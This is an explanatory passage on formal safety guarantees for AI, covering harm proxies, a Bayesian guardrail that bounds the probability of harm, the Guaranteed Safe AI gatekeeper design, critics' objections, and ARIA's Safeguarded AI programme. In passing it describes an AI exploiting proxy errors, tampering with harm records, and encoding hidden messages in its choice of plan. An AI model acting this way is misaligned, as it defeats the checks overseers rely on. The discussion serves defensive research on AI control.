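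Somebody still has to know that the 30 forbidden actions include all 10 harmful ones. That takes less knowledge than a full definition would, but the debate over viruses and cell entry showed that it does take some. Caution also works only if a safe option exists. A hospital program that forbids every doubtful treatment will let patients die, and if withholding treatment counts as harm, the program has no cautious choice.

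An earlier paper, *What is Harm?* (Young, 2025), calls for systems that operate safely despite incomplete specifications. Young's later paper proposes hardware limits on a machine's speed, force and reach that work whatever its software does, just as a circuit breaker trips at a certain current. For example, making a robot arm too weak to break a bone serves as a cautious specification, and engineers can measure the arm's strength without defining harm.

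Such limits suit the traditional meaning of harm in engineering. Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) explain in *Risk of What?* that system safety has for decades meant reducing physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. Governments and researchers now want AI safety to cover other harms, such as reinforcing social inequalities. A limit on force doesn't prevent those harms, or stop an AI from sending a dangerous order to a DNA supplier.

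### Learned specifications and proxies

If nobody can write a definition of harm, a neural network might learn one. People judge many examples as harmful or harmless, the network learns to predict their judgements, and its score serves as the specification. Nobody then has to choose a default for every case by hand, since the judges presumably apply their own sense of what people can expect. The score is still a proxy for harm, and any proof would show only that the code keeps the score on the right side of some threshold.

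A proxy can be accurate in ordinary use and fail when a capable system searches for the best way to satisfy it. Suppose one plan in 100 is harmful, and the network wrongly approves one harmful plan in 1,000. Someone who picks an approved plan at random will get a harmful one about once in 100,000 tries. Suppose instead that an AI examines a million plans and chooses the most profitable one that the network approves. About 10 of the million will be harmful plans that the network wrongly approved. If those plans are more profitable because they skip an expensive safeguard, the AI will almost always choose one of them, even though the network's error rate hasn't changed.

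This can happen without the AI intending any deception. A more capable system examines more plans, so it finds more of the mistakes, including kinds that no judge saw in training. Testing the network on typical plans gives little warning of them. Engineers can retrain the network on each failure they find, which helps, but they need a guarantee for all the plans the AI might reach. The DNA check has the same difficulty with its error bound *ε*.

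Hand-written proxies have this weakness too. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice, whose return varies widely around an expected $100. The assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever Alice would have received. An assistant that uses the variability of the return as a proxy for harm never makes the trade, however heavily it weighs variability. The trade can't make Alice worse off, but it leaves the variability unchanged. If the assistant weighs variability heavily enough, it cancels the investment, because that removes the variability.

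Richens and colleagues also prove a general result about "factual" scores, which depend only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as scores in standard machine learning do. Under mild conditions, for any factual score there is some change in the environment after which maximising the score leads to needless harm, even with retraining in the new environment. Harm is needless if another action would have been less harmful and at least as good on average.

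The treatment example shows why. Suppose treatment A harms 10 patients in 100. In one world, the 20 patients in 100 who die after treatment B would all have died anyway, so B harms nobody. In another world, they would all have lived otherwise, so B harms 20. The number of survivors under each treatment is the same in both worlds, so any score based on those numbers ranks the same treatment higher in both, and in one of them that treatment is the more harmful one. Human judges who see only the outcomes can't do better. The theorem assumes the counterfactual definition, so anyone who measures harm by average utility can reject its conclusion. It also shows only that a bad environment exists, not that a system is likely to encounter one.

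### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) represent harm as a yes-or-no variable *H* and leave its definition open. Their system assigns a probability to each of many theories of how the world works and updates these probabilities as observations arrive. Before an AI acts, the system uses each theory to estimate the chance that the action will lead to *H* = 1. A guardrail, a program that can block the action, then uses the estimate from the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible.

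Suppose there are four theories:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 30% | 2% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 5% | 90% |

The weighted average is 8.6%, so a guardrail that uses the average and blocks anything above 10% would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories by probability and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction *α* of the combined probability of that theory and all likelier ones. With *α* = 0.1, they keep theory 3, because 15 is about 16% of 95, and drop theory 4, because 5 is 5% of 100. The highest prediction among the remaining theories is 20%, so the guardrail blocks the action.

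In the main theorem, *p* is the probability that the system initially gave to the true theory, which nobody can identify for certain. If *α* < *δp*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the true chance of harm from any action never exceeds the highest prediction among the theories kept. This holds because, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, evidence never lowers the true theory's probability below *δp*, so the true theory always remains in the set.

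Raising the confidence of the guarantee loosens its bound on harm. If the four theories began as equally likely, *p* is 0.25, and with *α* = 0.1 the theorem gives a confidence of just under 60%. For 99% confidence, *α* must be below 0.0025, which brings Theory 4 back into the set and raises the bound on harm from 20% to 90%.

Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for independent observations from a fixed source. It holds once there is enough data, but the theorem does not show how much. The assumption about observations is unrealistic for most uses because an AI's actions change what it observes.

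Both bounds require the true theory to be on the list from the start. If it is missing, the probabilities may settle on the theory that best fits the observations, which can still be wrong about harm. The list must also be countable, which rules out treating every value of a continuous quantity as a separate theory. The probabilities must also be exact, but a practical system would estimate them with a neural network. Bengio and colleagues ask how to ensure that the AI proposing the actions has not learned to find loopholes in such an estimate, which is another case of optimising against a proxy.

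The researchers tested the guardrails on a simple gambling game. In each round, the player chooses one of 10 levers. The rewards depend on a hidden string of 10 binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible theories of how the levers pay out. If a reward exceeds a certain level, the machine explodes and the player "dies". This imitates a conflict between profit and safety, because the most rewarding levers are also the most dangerous. A game lasts up to 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting.

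With a small *α*, the guardrail blocked almost every lever, so there were few deaths and little reward. With *α* close to 1, it seldom blocked anything and deaths were frequent. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the average prediction, sometimes better and sometimes worse. When a lever had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large *α* usually led the guardrail to underestimate the danger. For 95% confidence in this game, *α* would have to be below about 0.00005.

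A guardrail given the true theory also allowed many deaths when it permitted a 10% risk in each round. Over 25 rounds, that risk gives a 93% chance of dying. A specification for a system that acts many times therefore needs a limit on total risk, or an extremely low limit for each action.

The game was a favourable test, since the true theory was always on the list and the computer could calculate every probability. It supports the mathematics but shows that the bound can be too cautious to be useful even with 1,024 theories. The paper appeared at a conference in 2025. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a forum note on the result, calls it an honest first step and regards two of its requirements, that the list is countable and that it includes a true theory, as the next problems to solve. In another paper from 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain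 the world and estimate probabilities without pursuing its own goals. The forum note mentions a published objection that a system can't learn causes without acting, which would matter for any definition of harm that depends on causes.

In the game, the researchers defined harm as a reward above a fixed level. Outside the game, *H* must be defined some other way. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers need a process that produces data about harm, rather than a written safety constraint. They leave the design of that process to future work.

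A developer could also state the rule in ordinary language and let the system treat each reading of it as a separate theory. This is probably the best way to handle the disputes over definitions. A system unsure which definition of harm its owner meant could assume the higher figure for each treatment, 16 for A and 20 for B, and be safe under either definition without anyone having to choose between them. At least one of the plausible readings must still be right, however, and readings that treat inaction as harmful may lead the guardrail to reject every option. When that happened in the game, the round ended, but a hospital has no equivalent way to stop.

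The data can also be misleading. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory in which *H* = 1 when harm occurs with one in which *H* = 1 when somebody records it. While the records are accurate, the observations favour neither theory. If an AI tampers with the records, the observations start to favour the wrong one. With a small enough *α*, both theories are likely to remain in the set until the first failure, so a guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering, provided the true theory counts tampering as harm.

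Under a counterfactual definition of harm, even honest records are not enough to determine whether a treatment harmed a patient. A hospital can record that a patient died on treatment B, but not whether the same patient would have lived without it. Treating more patients therefore doesn't change the relative probabilities of theories that differ only on that point.

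## Guaranteed Safe AI and Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues designed belongs to a family of methods that Dalrymple and colleagues named Guaranteed Safe AI in a 2024 position paper. Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro helped write the paper, which is the advocates' fullest answer to the objection that proofs can't extend to the real world. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, has put £59 million into a programme that develops the same ideas.

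Dalrymple and colleagues begin with the weakness of testing. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months before releasing it, and users found ways round its safety measures within a day. In bridge building, their comparison, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. They want AI developers to meet a similar standard by stating a limit on how often something may go wrong and giving an argument that outsiders can check. The comparison is a better argument for good models than for proofs, since bridge engineers also rely on measurement and safety margins.

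### World model, specification and verifier

Under this plan, an AI does not act on the world directly. It proposes an action, a plan or a piece of code, and a program called a gatekeeper lets the proposal through only if it passes a check. The check has three components:

- A world model predicts what would happen if the proposal went ahead.
- A safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable.
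- A verifier works out whether the proposal meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a limit on the probability of failure.

The AI follows a policy *π*, a rule for choosing actions based on its past observations. For each state of the world and each action, the world model *m* gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification *ψ* assigns each pair (*π*, *m*) a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability of staying safe. The verifier calculates or estimates *ψ*(*π*, *m*), and the system passes if the result lies in an acceptable range, which the public should ideally help choose.

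The model gives a set of distributions because some uncertainties have no known odds. Engineers may know that a valve fails once in 10,000 uses, but nobody knows the probability that a particular person will ignore an alarm. Dalrymple and colleagues would include every way the person might behave and require the verifier to check them all. Engineers calculate the safe following distance for cars in the same way, by allowing for any braking by the driver in front up to a stated limit. They don't need to know which behaviour is likely, but they must include what the person actually does. The collision-avoidance proofs omitted one such behaviour, a crew obeying the controller instead of the advisory.

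Because the verifier checks proposals, the AI can remain a neural network that nobody understands. An alternative is to distill the network into code and verify the code. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss which approach would be easier, but leave the question to experiment. The rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well, so a readable model of the world may be easier to write than a readable version of the AI. Even with distillation, a proof that covers what happens outside the computer still needs a world model.

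Unlike the scores that developers usually train AI to maximise, the specification must also be possible to satisfy completely, so that an AI gains nothing by optimising further. This removes one source of pressure on a proxy, but not all of it. The AI that searched a million plans for the most profitable one also only had to pass a threshold, and it still chose a harmful plan that the network had wrongly approved.

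An AI could also hide a message in its choice among acceptable proposals. If 1,024 plans would all pass, picking one can send 10 bits to another AI. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. This would work for sorting numbers, where the specification allows a single output. There are usually many acceptable plans for running a factory, and in such cases Ammann would settle for a limit on how much information the choice can carry.

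### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models and specifications by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

| Level | World model | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | None |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The judgement of a group of people |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people wrote | Ordinary language, which a black-box AI interprets |
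| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic, with neural networks to recognise some human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Formal parts that AI writes and people audit |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formal rules for safety as a whole |
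| 7 | – | Everything that people might want, in every context |

A separate scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10. Most of its lower levels are kinds of testing, and Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. At level 8, tests come with a formula for how much they leave uncovered. Level 9 provides an upper bound on the true probability of failure, or a proof that it is zero. At level 10, the proof is short enough for people to read.

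A guarantee requires a mathematical specification and a world model that people have reason to trust, so level 0 in the table can't support one. Human judgement at level 1 gives a verifier no mathematical statement to prove, and a proof that relied on a black-box simulator or interpreter would depend on something nobody can inspect. The clearest candidates for a guarantee begin at level 3 in both columns. The specification for keeping two aircraft apart is at that level, and the formal definitions of harm are attempts at level 6. The binary adder's world model is in effect at level 5, because the adder's sums are right whatever happens outside the computer.

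Dalrymple and colleagues place hand-built engineering models, such as those for aircraft controllers, at level 4 or 5. That rating seems generous. The assumption that a pilot will react within five seconds was not derived from physics, and the hand-built assumption about shock absorbers at Warsaw was false.

### How model errors accumulate

A proof about a world model can still say something about the real world if engineers know how often the model is wrong. Suppose a policy is safe for *n* steps as long as the model is right. Suppose also that at each step, if the model has been right so far, it goes wrong with probability at most *ε*. The policy then stays safe in reality with probability at least

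(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

| | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 0.001 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| *ε* = 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

A controller that makes one decision a second takes 1,000 steps in under 17 minutes. With a model that is 99.9% reliable at each step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for that long is about 37%. The actual probability may be much higher, because a wrong prediction often does no harm, but the proof doesn't show that.

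The bound depends on the condition "if the model has been right so far". If engineers know only that each step, taken on its own, has a 0.1% chance of error, the errors might all fall in different runs, so that every run of 1,000 steps contains one. The highest probability of an error-free run that they can guarantee is then 1 − *nε*, which is zero.

The value of *ε* has to come from observation. If a model has matched reality for *N* independent steps, standard statistics supports an *ε* of about 3/*N* with 95% confidence. An *ε* of 0.00001 therefore requires about 300,000 error-free steps under the conditions in which the AI will work. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that those conditions will change, partly because powerful AI will create new situations.

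They also suggest approving an AI for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. A shorter period makes the proof easier, but ten periods of 100 steps are as risky as one of 1,000 unless something improves in between. The improvement comes from comparing the model with new observations and correcting it before the next period starts.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

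Dickson's critique of formal verification extends beyond DNA to examples such as the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. About half of all Mars missions have failed, but one analysis attributes only roughly 20% of the risk to software, and the proof did not address the rest. Dickson adds that proofs about drones or DNA machines would be so valuable that some would already exist if they were practical. Omohundro accepts that their absence is some evidence of difficulty, but expects stronger attackers and more capable AI to change what is necessary and what is feasible.

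Dickson's most general objection is that a proof applies to a model of the world rather than to the world itself. Ammann answers with sound over-approximation: a model can bound a temperature below 50 without predicting its value. A proof can also give a rigorous bound without certainty, such as at most a 1% chance of failure. Ammann's example of a useful simplification is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned entirely in simulation. The ball's contact with the bat's soft rubber was hard to simulate, but adding three springs to the model made it good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann notes that the springs have no proven error bound. In table tennis, a misjudged bounce does little harm.

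Another objection is that nobody can measure the starting state of a complex system in enough detail. Omohundro's answer is that a proof need not predict the system's path. Take a weight of mass *m* that slides without friction on the end of a spring of stiffness *k*. If *x* is its distance from the resting point and *v* is its speed, its energy

*E* = ½*mv*² + ½*kx*²

never changes. The weight can therefore never be further from its resting point than √(2*E*/*k*). With a stiffness of 200 newtons per metre and an energy of at most 1 joule, that limit is 10 centimetres, for all time and wherever the weight started. Friction only lowers the energy, so the limit survives it. It doesn't survive somebody pushing the weight, so W must include the assumption that nobody will.

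A reader doubted that anything as complex as a brain-sized neural network would have such a neat property. Omohundro agreed that the behaviour of intelligent systems is hard to predict in detail, but said that people can impose limits on it and prove that the systems stay within them.

Dickson also argues that AI will not help with modelling in time. AI is good at proofs, but the hardest work comes earlier, in describing the world and stating what people want. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on problems such as modelling cells, so an AI that only equals an expert might not change much. Dickson expects major help to require superintelligence, which would come too late. Ammann replies that AI can already assist human modellers, much as it assists programmers. It can draft parts of a model, search the scientific literature for hypotheses, and produce surprising consequences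 that reveal a mistake. Ammann doesn't want to automate the work completely, because people should be able to audit every model.

Later events have partly supported both of them. The vericoding results show how quickly AI has improved at proofs, and AI now writes good specifications for many small programs. But a world model for biology also needs experiments, and faster modelling doesn't make their results arrive sooner.

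Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI that could reliably carry out a complicated plan to harm humanity would need an accurate picture of the world, so if such an AI is possible, an accurate enough world model is too. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan, while a verifier needs limits that hold for every plan it might approve. The attacker's knowledge may also exist only inside a neural network, where no expert can audit it.

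Dickson's last objection is that a proof describes a design, and a buyer can't tell whether the actual machine matches it. The machine may have a manufacturing defect or a back door. The problem is worse for a chatbot, which runs on a remote computer that the user never sees. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication. A tamper-resistant chip could hold a secret key and use it to sign a statement of which program it is running, and the user could compare that statement with the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro want such chips to erase their keys when they detect tampering. The signed statement would identify the program, but people would still have to trust the chip's maker.

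### Can physics supply the world model?

Omohundro's claim that known physics covers everything in ordinary experience led to a long argument, because it suggests a way to build world models that nobody could dispute. The claim relies on the physicist Sean Carroll, who holds that current theory accounts for everyday processes at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts, compared with less than 10 electronvolts for a chemical bond.

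Dalrymple and colleagues describe how a proof could use this. At level 4 in the table, a model is a sound abstraction of physics, meaning every step the real system can take has a matching step in the model. The specification would also have to require the system to stay within the conditions where the theory holds. They acknowledge that producing and checking such models would take immense computing power. They suggest building the models in layers, as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

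One participant defended Omohundro by arguing that scientists usually know what each layer leaves out. For example, nobody includes the gravity between water molecules when calculating how water freezes, because it is far too weak to matter. The critics replied that engineers rely on measurement and safety margins. The defender still thought an unlimited computer could calculate water's freezing point from known physics, but probably agreed with the critics about formal verification.

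Both positions can be right, since a complete theory of physics need not provide a usable world model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves note that even a perfect model of physics would not show whether a molecule is toxic, because that depends on what human cells contain, which has to be learned from observation.

### The argument from Gödel's completeness theorem

Tegmark and Omohundro called their 2023 paper "the only path to controllable AGI", and Gödel's completeness theorem is the first step in their argument for the word "only". The theorem concerns a set of axioms *T* and a statement *φ* in first-order logic, the standard logic of mathematics:

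If *φ* is true in every model of *T*, then *T* proves *φ*.

A "model" here is any mathematical structure in which the axioms are true. So if *T* does not prove *φ*, then *φ* is false in at least one such structure. Tegmark and Omohundro take this to mean that an AI could actually violate the safety property *φ*.

But the structure in which *φ* is false doesn't have to be the real world. Suppose *T* includes the axiom that a door opens only for somebody with the key, and *φ* is "no burglar gets in". *T* doesn't prove *φ*, because its axioms are also true of a world in which a burglar has the key. If the only key is really at the bottom of the sea, no burglar can get in. An engineer could add the key's location to *T* and obtain a proof, but that proof would depend on the key staying there.

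Tegmark and Omohundro support the step by pointing out that even the largest computers have a finite number of states. This helps if *T* describes one computer completely, including how it starts and what inputs it can receive. A property of that computer then either holds in every state it can reach or fails in a state it can actually reach. However, "no one gets hurt" is not a property of a computer's states, so applying the argument to it requires describing people and their surroundings in *T* as completely as the computer. The argument therefore depends on the formal model of the world that critics say nobody can build.

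The theorem also gives no limit on the length of a proof. A computer with one gigabyte of memory has about 2^8,000,000,000 possible states, too many for a written proof to go through one at a time. Many properties have much shorter proofs, but failing to find one does not show that a system is unsafe. Omohundro has since made the more modest claim that a complex system without a proof is very likely to be unsafe. That claim rests on experience, and the records of Linux and seL4 support it for software.

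### Replacing "safe" with "recoverable"

When a system is too complex to verify or its model might be wrong, advocates add a backup controller, a simpler program that engineers can verify and that takes over when necessary. In the version Ammann describes, the black-box simplex architecture, nobody has to prove that the main controller is safe. The system only has to stay in states from which the backup controller could still bring it to safety.

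Suppose a neural network drives a cart towards a wall, and the backup controller only brakes, at 2 m/s². A cart with speed *v* needs *v*²/4 metres to stop. The cart starts 10 metres from the wall at 3 m/s, and the network accelerates it at 1 m/s².

| | Distance to wall | Speed | Distance needed to stop | Recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 m | 3 m/s | 2.25 m | Yes |
| After 1 second | 6.5 m | 4 m/s | 4 m | Yes |
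| After 2 seconds | 2 m | 5 m/s | 6.25 m | No |

After two seconds the cart has not hit anything, but a collision is certain. Ammann would therefore look at least two steps ahead. At the start, the system predicts that two seconds under the network would make the cart unrecoverable, so it lets the network drive for one second and then switches to the brakes. The cart stops 2.5 metres from the wall. The proof does not depend on how the network works and only has to cover what the network might do over the next two seconds.

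This method reduces the problem of short guarantees, but it still relies on a model of the brakes. If the floor is wet and the cart can brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 8 metres to stop from 4 m/s but has only 6.5. To catch such errors, advocates add a runtime monitor, which compares sensor readings with the world model's predictions and triggers the backup if they disagree. Here the monitor would detect the wet floor too late, when the cart began to brake. A monitor works well for errors that can be detected before the danger arises, so engineers might have the cart test its brakes before setting off.

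A backup controller also needs a safe state to aim for. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that nobody can simply switch off the controller of a moving car. The usual substitute is to pull over, which the Cruise car was doing when it dragged the pedestrian. No controller can undo the harm once a company has shipped a dangerous piece of DNA or an AI has published instructions for making a weapon, so requiring states to be "recoverable" rules out no more than requiring them to be "safe" did.

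### Where Ammann expects guarantees to work

Ammann doesn't claim that Guaranteed Safe AI will deal with every risk. It is meant for systems capable enough that direct contact with people would be dangerous, but not capable enough to discover new physics by thought alone. The approach would contain such a system and extract useful work from it, but would not give it good goals. Ammann recommends it for fields that scientists understand well and where small differences don't grow into large ones, such as electricity grids, supply chains and research management.

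People are part of those systems too, but their behaviour often averages out. Suppose a million homes each have a 1% chance of boiling a 2-kilowatt kettle at a given moment. If they act independently, the number of kettles boiling will almost certainly be between 9,500 and 10,500, so a grid operator can plan for about 20 megawatts without predicting what any one home will do. The calculation fails at half-time in a televised football match, when many people boil kettles at once, but the operator can allow for that because it has happened before.

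A chatbot has no such average, because one person's response to one answer can cause harm. Dickson points out that a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and that a user can send a chatbot's answer anywhere. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that a formal ban on harmful advice would need a very detailed world model. They consider forbidding only advice that the AI "believes" to be harmful, but that would require a reliable way to read beliefs from a neural network. Ammann considers natural language too open for a formal specification of safety, and doesn't recommend the method for chatbots.

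The advocates and Dickson agree on this point, which excludes the general-purpose assistants that most people use. Ammann responds that many narrow guarantees could add up. If power stations, water supplies and widely used software had them, an AI or a person who wanted to cause a disaster would have fewer ways to do it.

### ARIA's change of plan

Dalrymple launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success would help build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper.

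| Part of the programme | Original plan | Since the change |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | A language and platform for world models, specifications and proofs | A wider toolkit, with another £18 million |
| Machine learning | £18 million for a non-profit to develop AI that could use the tools | Cancelled in November 2025 |
| Applications | "Gatekeeper AI" for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Cybersecurity first |

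ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, lists 22 teams working on the theory behind the tools. Engineers in different fields describe systems in different mathematical languages, and the teams are trying to create a common foundation for these languages. On the applications side, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams across Britain would work on quantitative guarantees.

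One application project, SAILS, deals with pharmaceutical supply chains. According to the November 2026 version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of its processes and identified promising uses for AI. It is now building and testing systems with industrial partners. The published results can be used to build a world model, but a guarantee for a working supply chain would require further work.

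In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the machine-learning phase was cancelled. Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Dalrymple said AI companies would soon supply the abilities the programme had planned to pay for, and the selection would probably have ended with no winner.

In early 2026, ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in cyber-physical systems, where software controls physical processes. It said rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available. This weakens the case for gatekeepers, because anyone who can download a powerful model can run it without a gatekeeper. Existing application projects will continue to their planned end.

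Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the programme's thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million to tools and gave another reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient to AI and is due to finish at the end of 2027.

### Tools for checking assumptions

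The 2026 thesis largely agrees with critics about where the difficulty lies. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must therefore understand and audit carefully. ARIA is funding tools to show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, and others to help people state what they know when the knowledge is incomplete or divided among several organisations. Such tools might have exposed the conflicting figures behind the Warsaw accident.

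Some of the tools will find quantities that work like the energy of the spring. Suppose a function *V* never increases while a controller is running. If *V* is at most 5 at the start and above 5 in every unsafe state, the system can never become unsafe. Finding such a function by hand may be impractical for a power grid with a neural controller, but an AI can train a second network to supply one, and a checker can confirm that it meets these conditions. The result still depends on the model of the grid and on which states people have marked as unsafe.

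The thesis also gives an example of a specification, a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This has the same problem as the formal definitions of harm, because somebody has to decide what "doing nothing" means. For a grid controller, it might mean keeping every switch as it is, handing control to a human operator or using last year's software. Whether a controller passes could depend on which of these is chosen.

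ARIA has asked social scientists to work on who should make such choices. They will study ways for the people affected to deliberate about acceptable risks, and formulas for combining their preferences when they disagree. For example, a hospital and a factory may disagree about who should lose power first in a shortage. Deliberation can make the choice more legitimate, but it can't show that the world model is accurate.

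The same part of the programme covers Dickson's objection about identifying the machine. One open challenge Ammann lists is how an outsider can know that a proof refers to the system in question and not another. Existing cryptographic methods help, but Ammann writes that adapting them will take more work.

### Starting with cybersecurity

ARIA's May 2026 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £20 million for verified software and for attempts to break it. Teams work in eight-week cycles. They spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and in the last week they study the results and choose the next target. The attackers can watch the whole development process. ARIA wants AI to reduce the labour that verification requires, since verifying seL4 took people about 27 years of combined work.

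According to the call, attacks are necessary even with proofs because the specification may be incomplete, the list of threats may omit a real route of attack, and assumptions may fail when people use the software. ARIA nevertheless argues that defenders can gain a lasting advantage in "pure cyber", its term for attacks that consist only of sending bits to a machine. If engineers specify every acceptable behaviour and prove that the code never departs from it, there are no vulnerabilities left for an attacker to find.

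That definition leaves out deception of people, misconfigured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical leaks. The rule about valid credentials had much the same gaps. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the cost for other defences to prevent.

By November 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

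### Whether the change supports the critics

ARIA's reasons for changing course are faster AI progress, the open availability of powerful models and the poor prospects for an international agreement. Dalrymple also said that feedback comes sooner in information technology, which matters when AI may transform society within a few years. None of these reasons is that a world model proved impossible to build, and all of them would apply even if Dickson was wrong about physical systems.

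Faster progress only partly undercuts Dickson's claim that help from AI would come too late. The cancelled phase was meant to produce AI that could use the programme's tools, and Dickson already expected AI to become good at proofs.

Still, when ARIA needed results quickly, it chose a field where W is unusually small, and made W smaller by excluding people and physical leaks. Critics can fairly say that advocates have postponed the harder test. Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration project, and the second round of cyber-physical work might have provided one, such as an AI that balances part of a power grid under a proven limit on blackouts. Engineers could have compared that limit with the number of blackouts that occurred. Ammann still plans to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and has left open whether to invite new applications in 2027.
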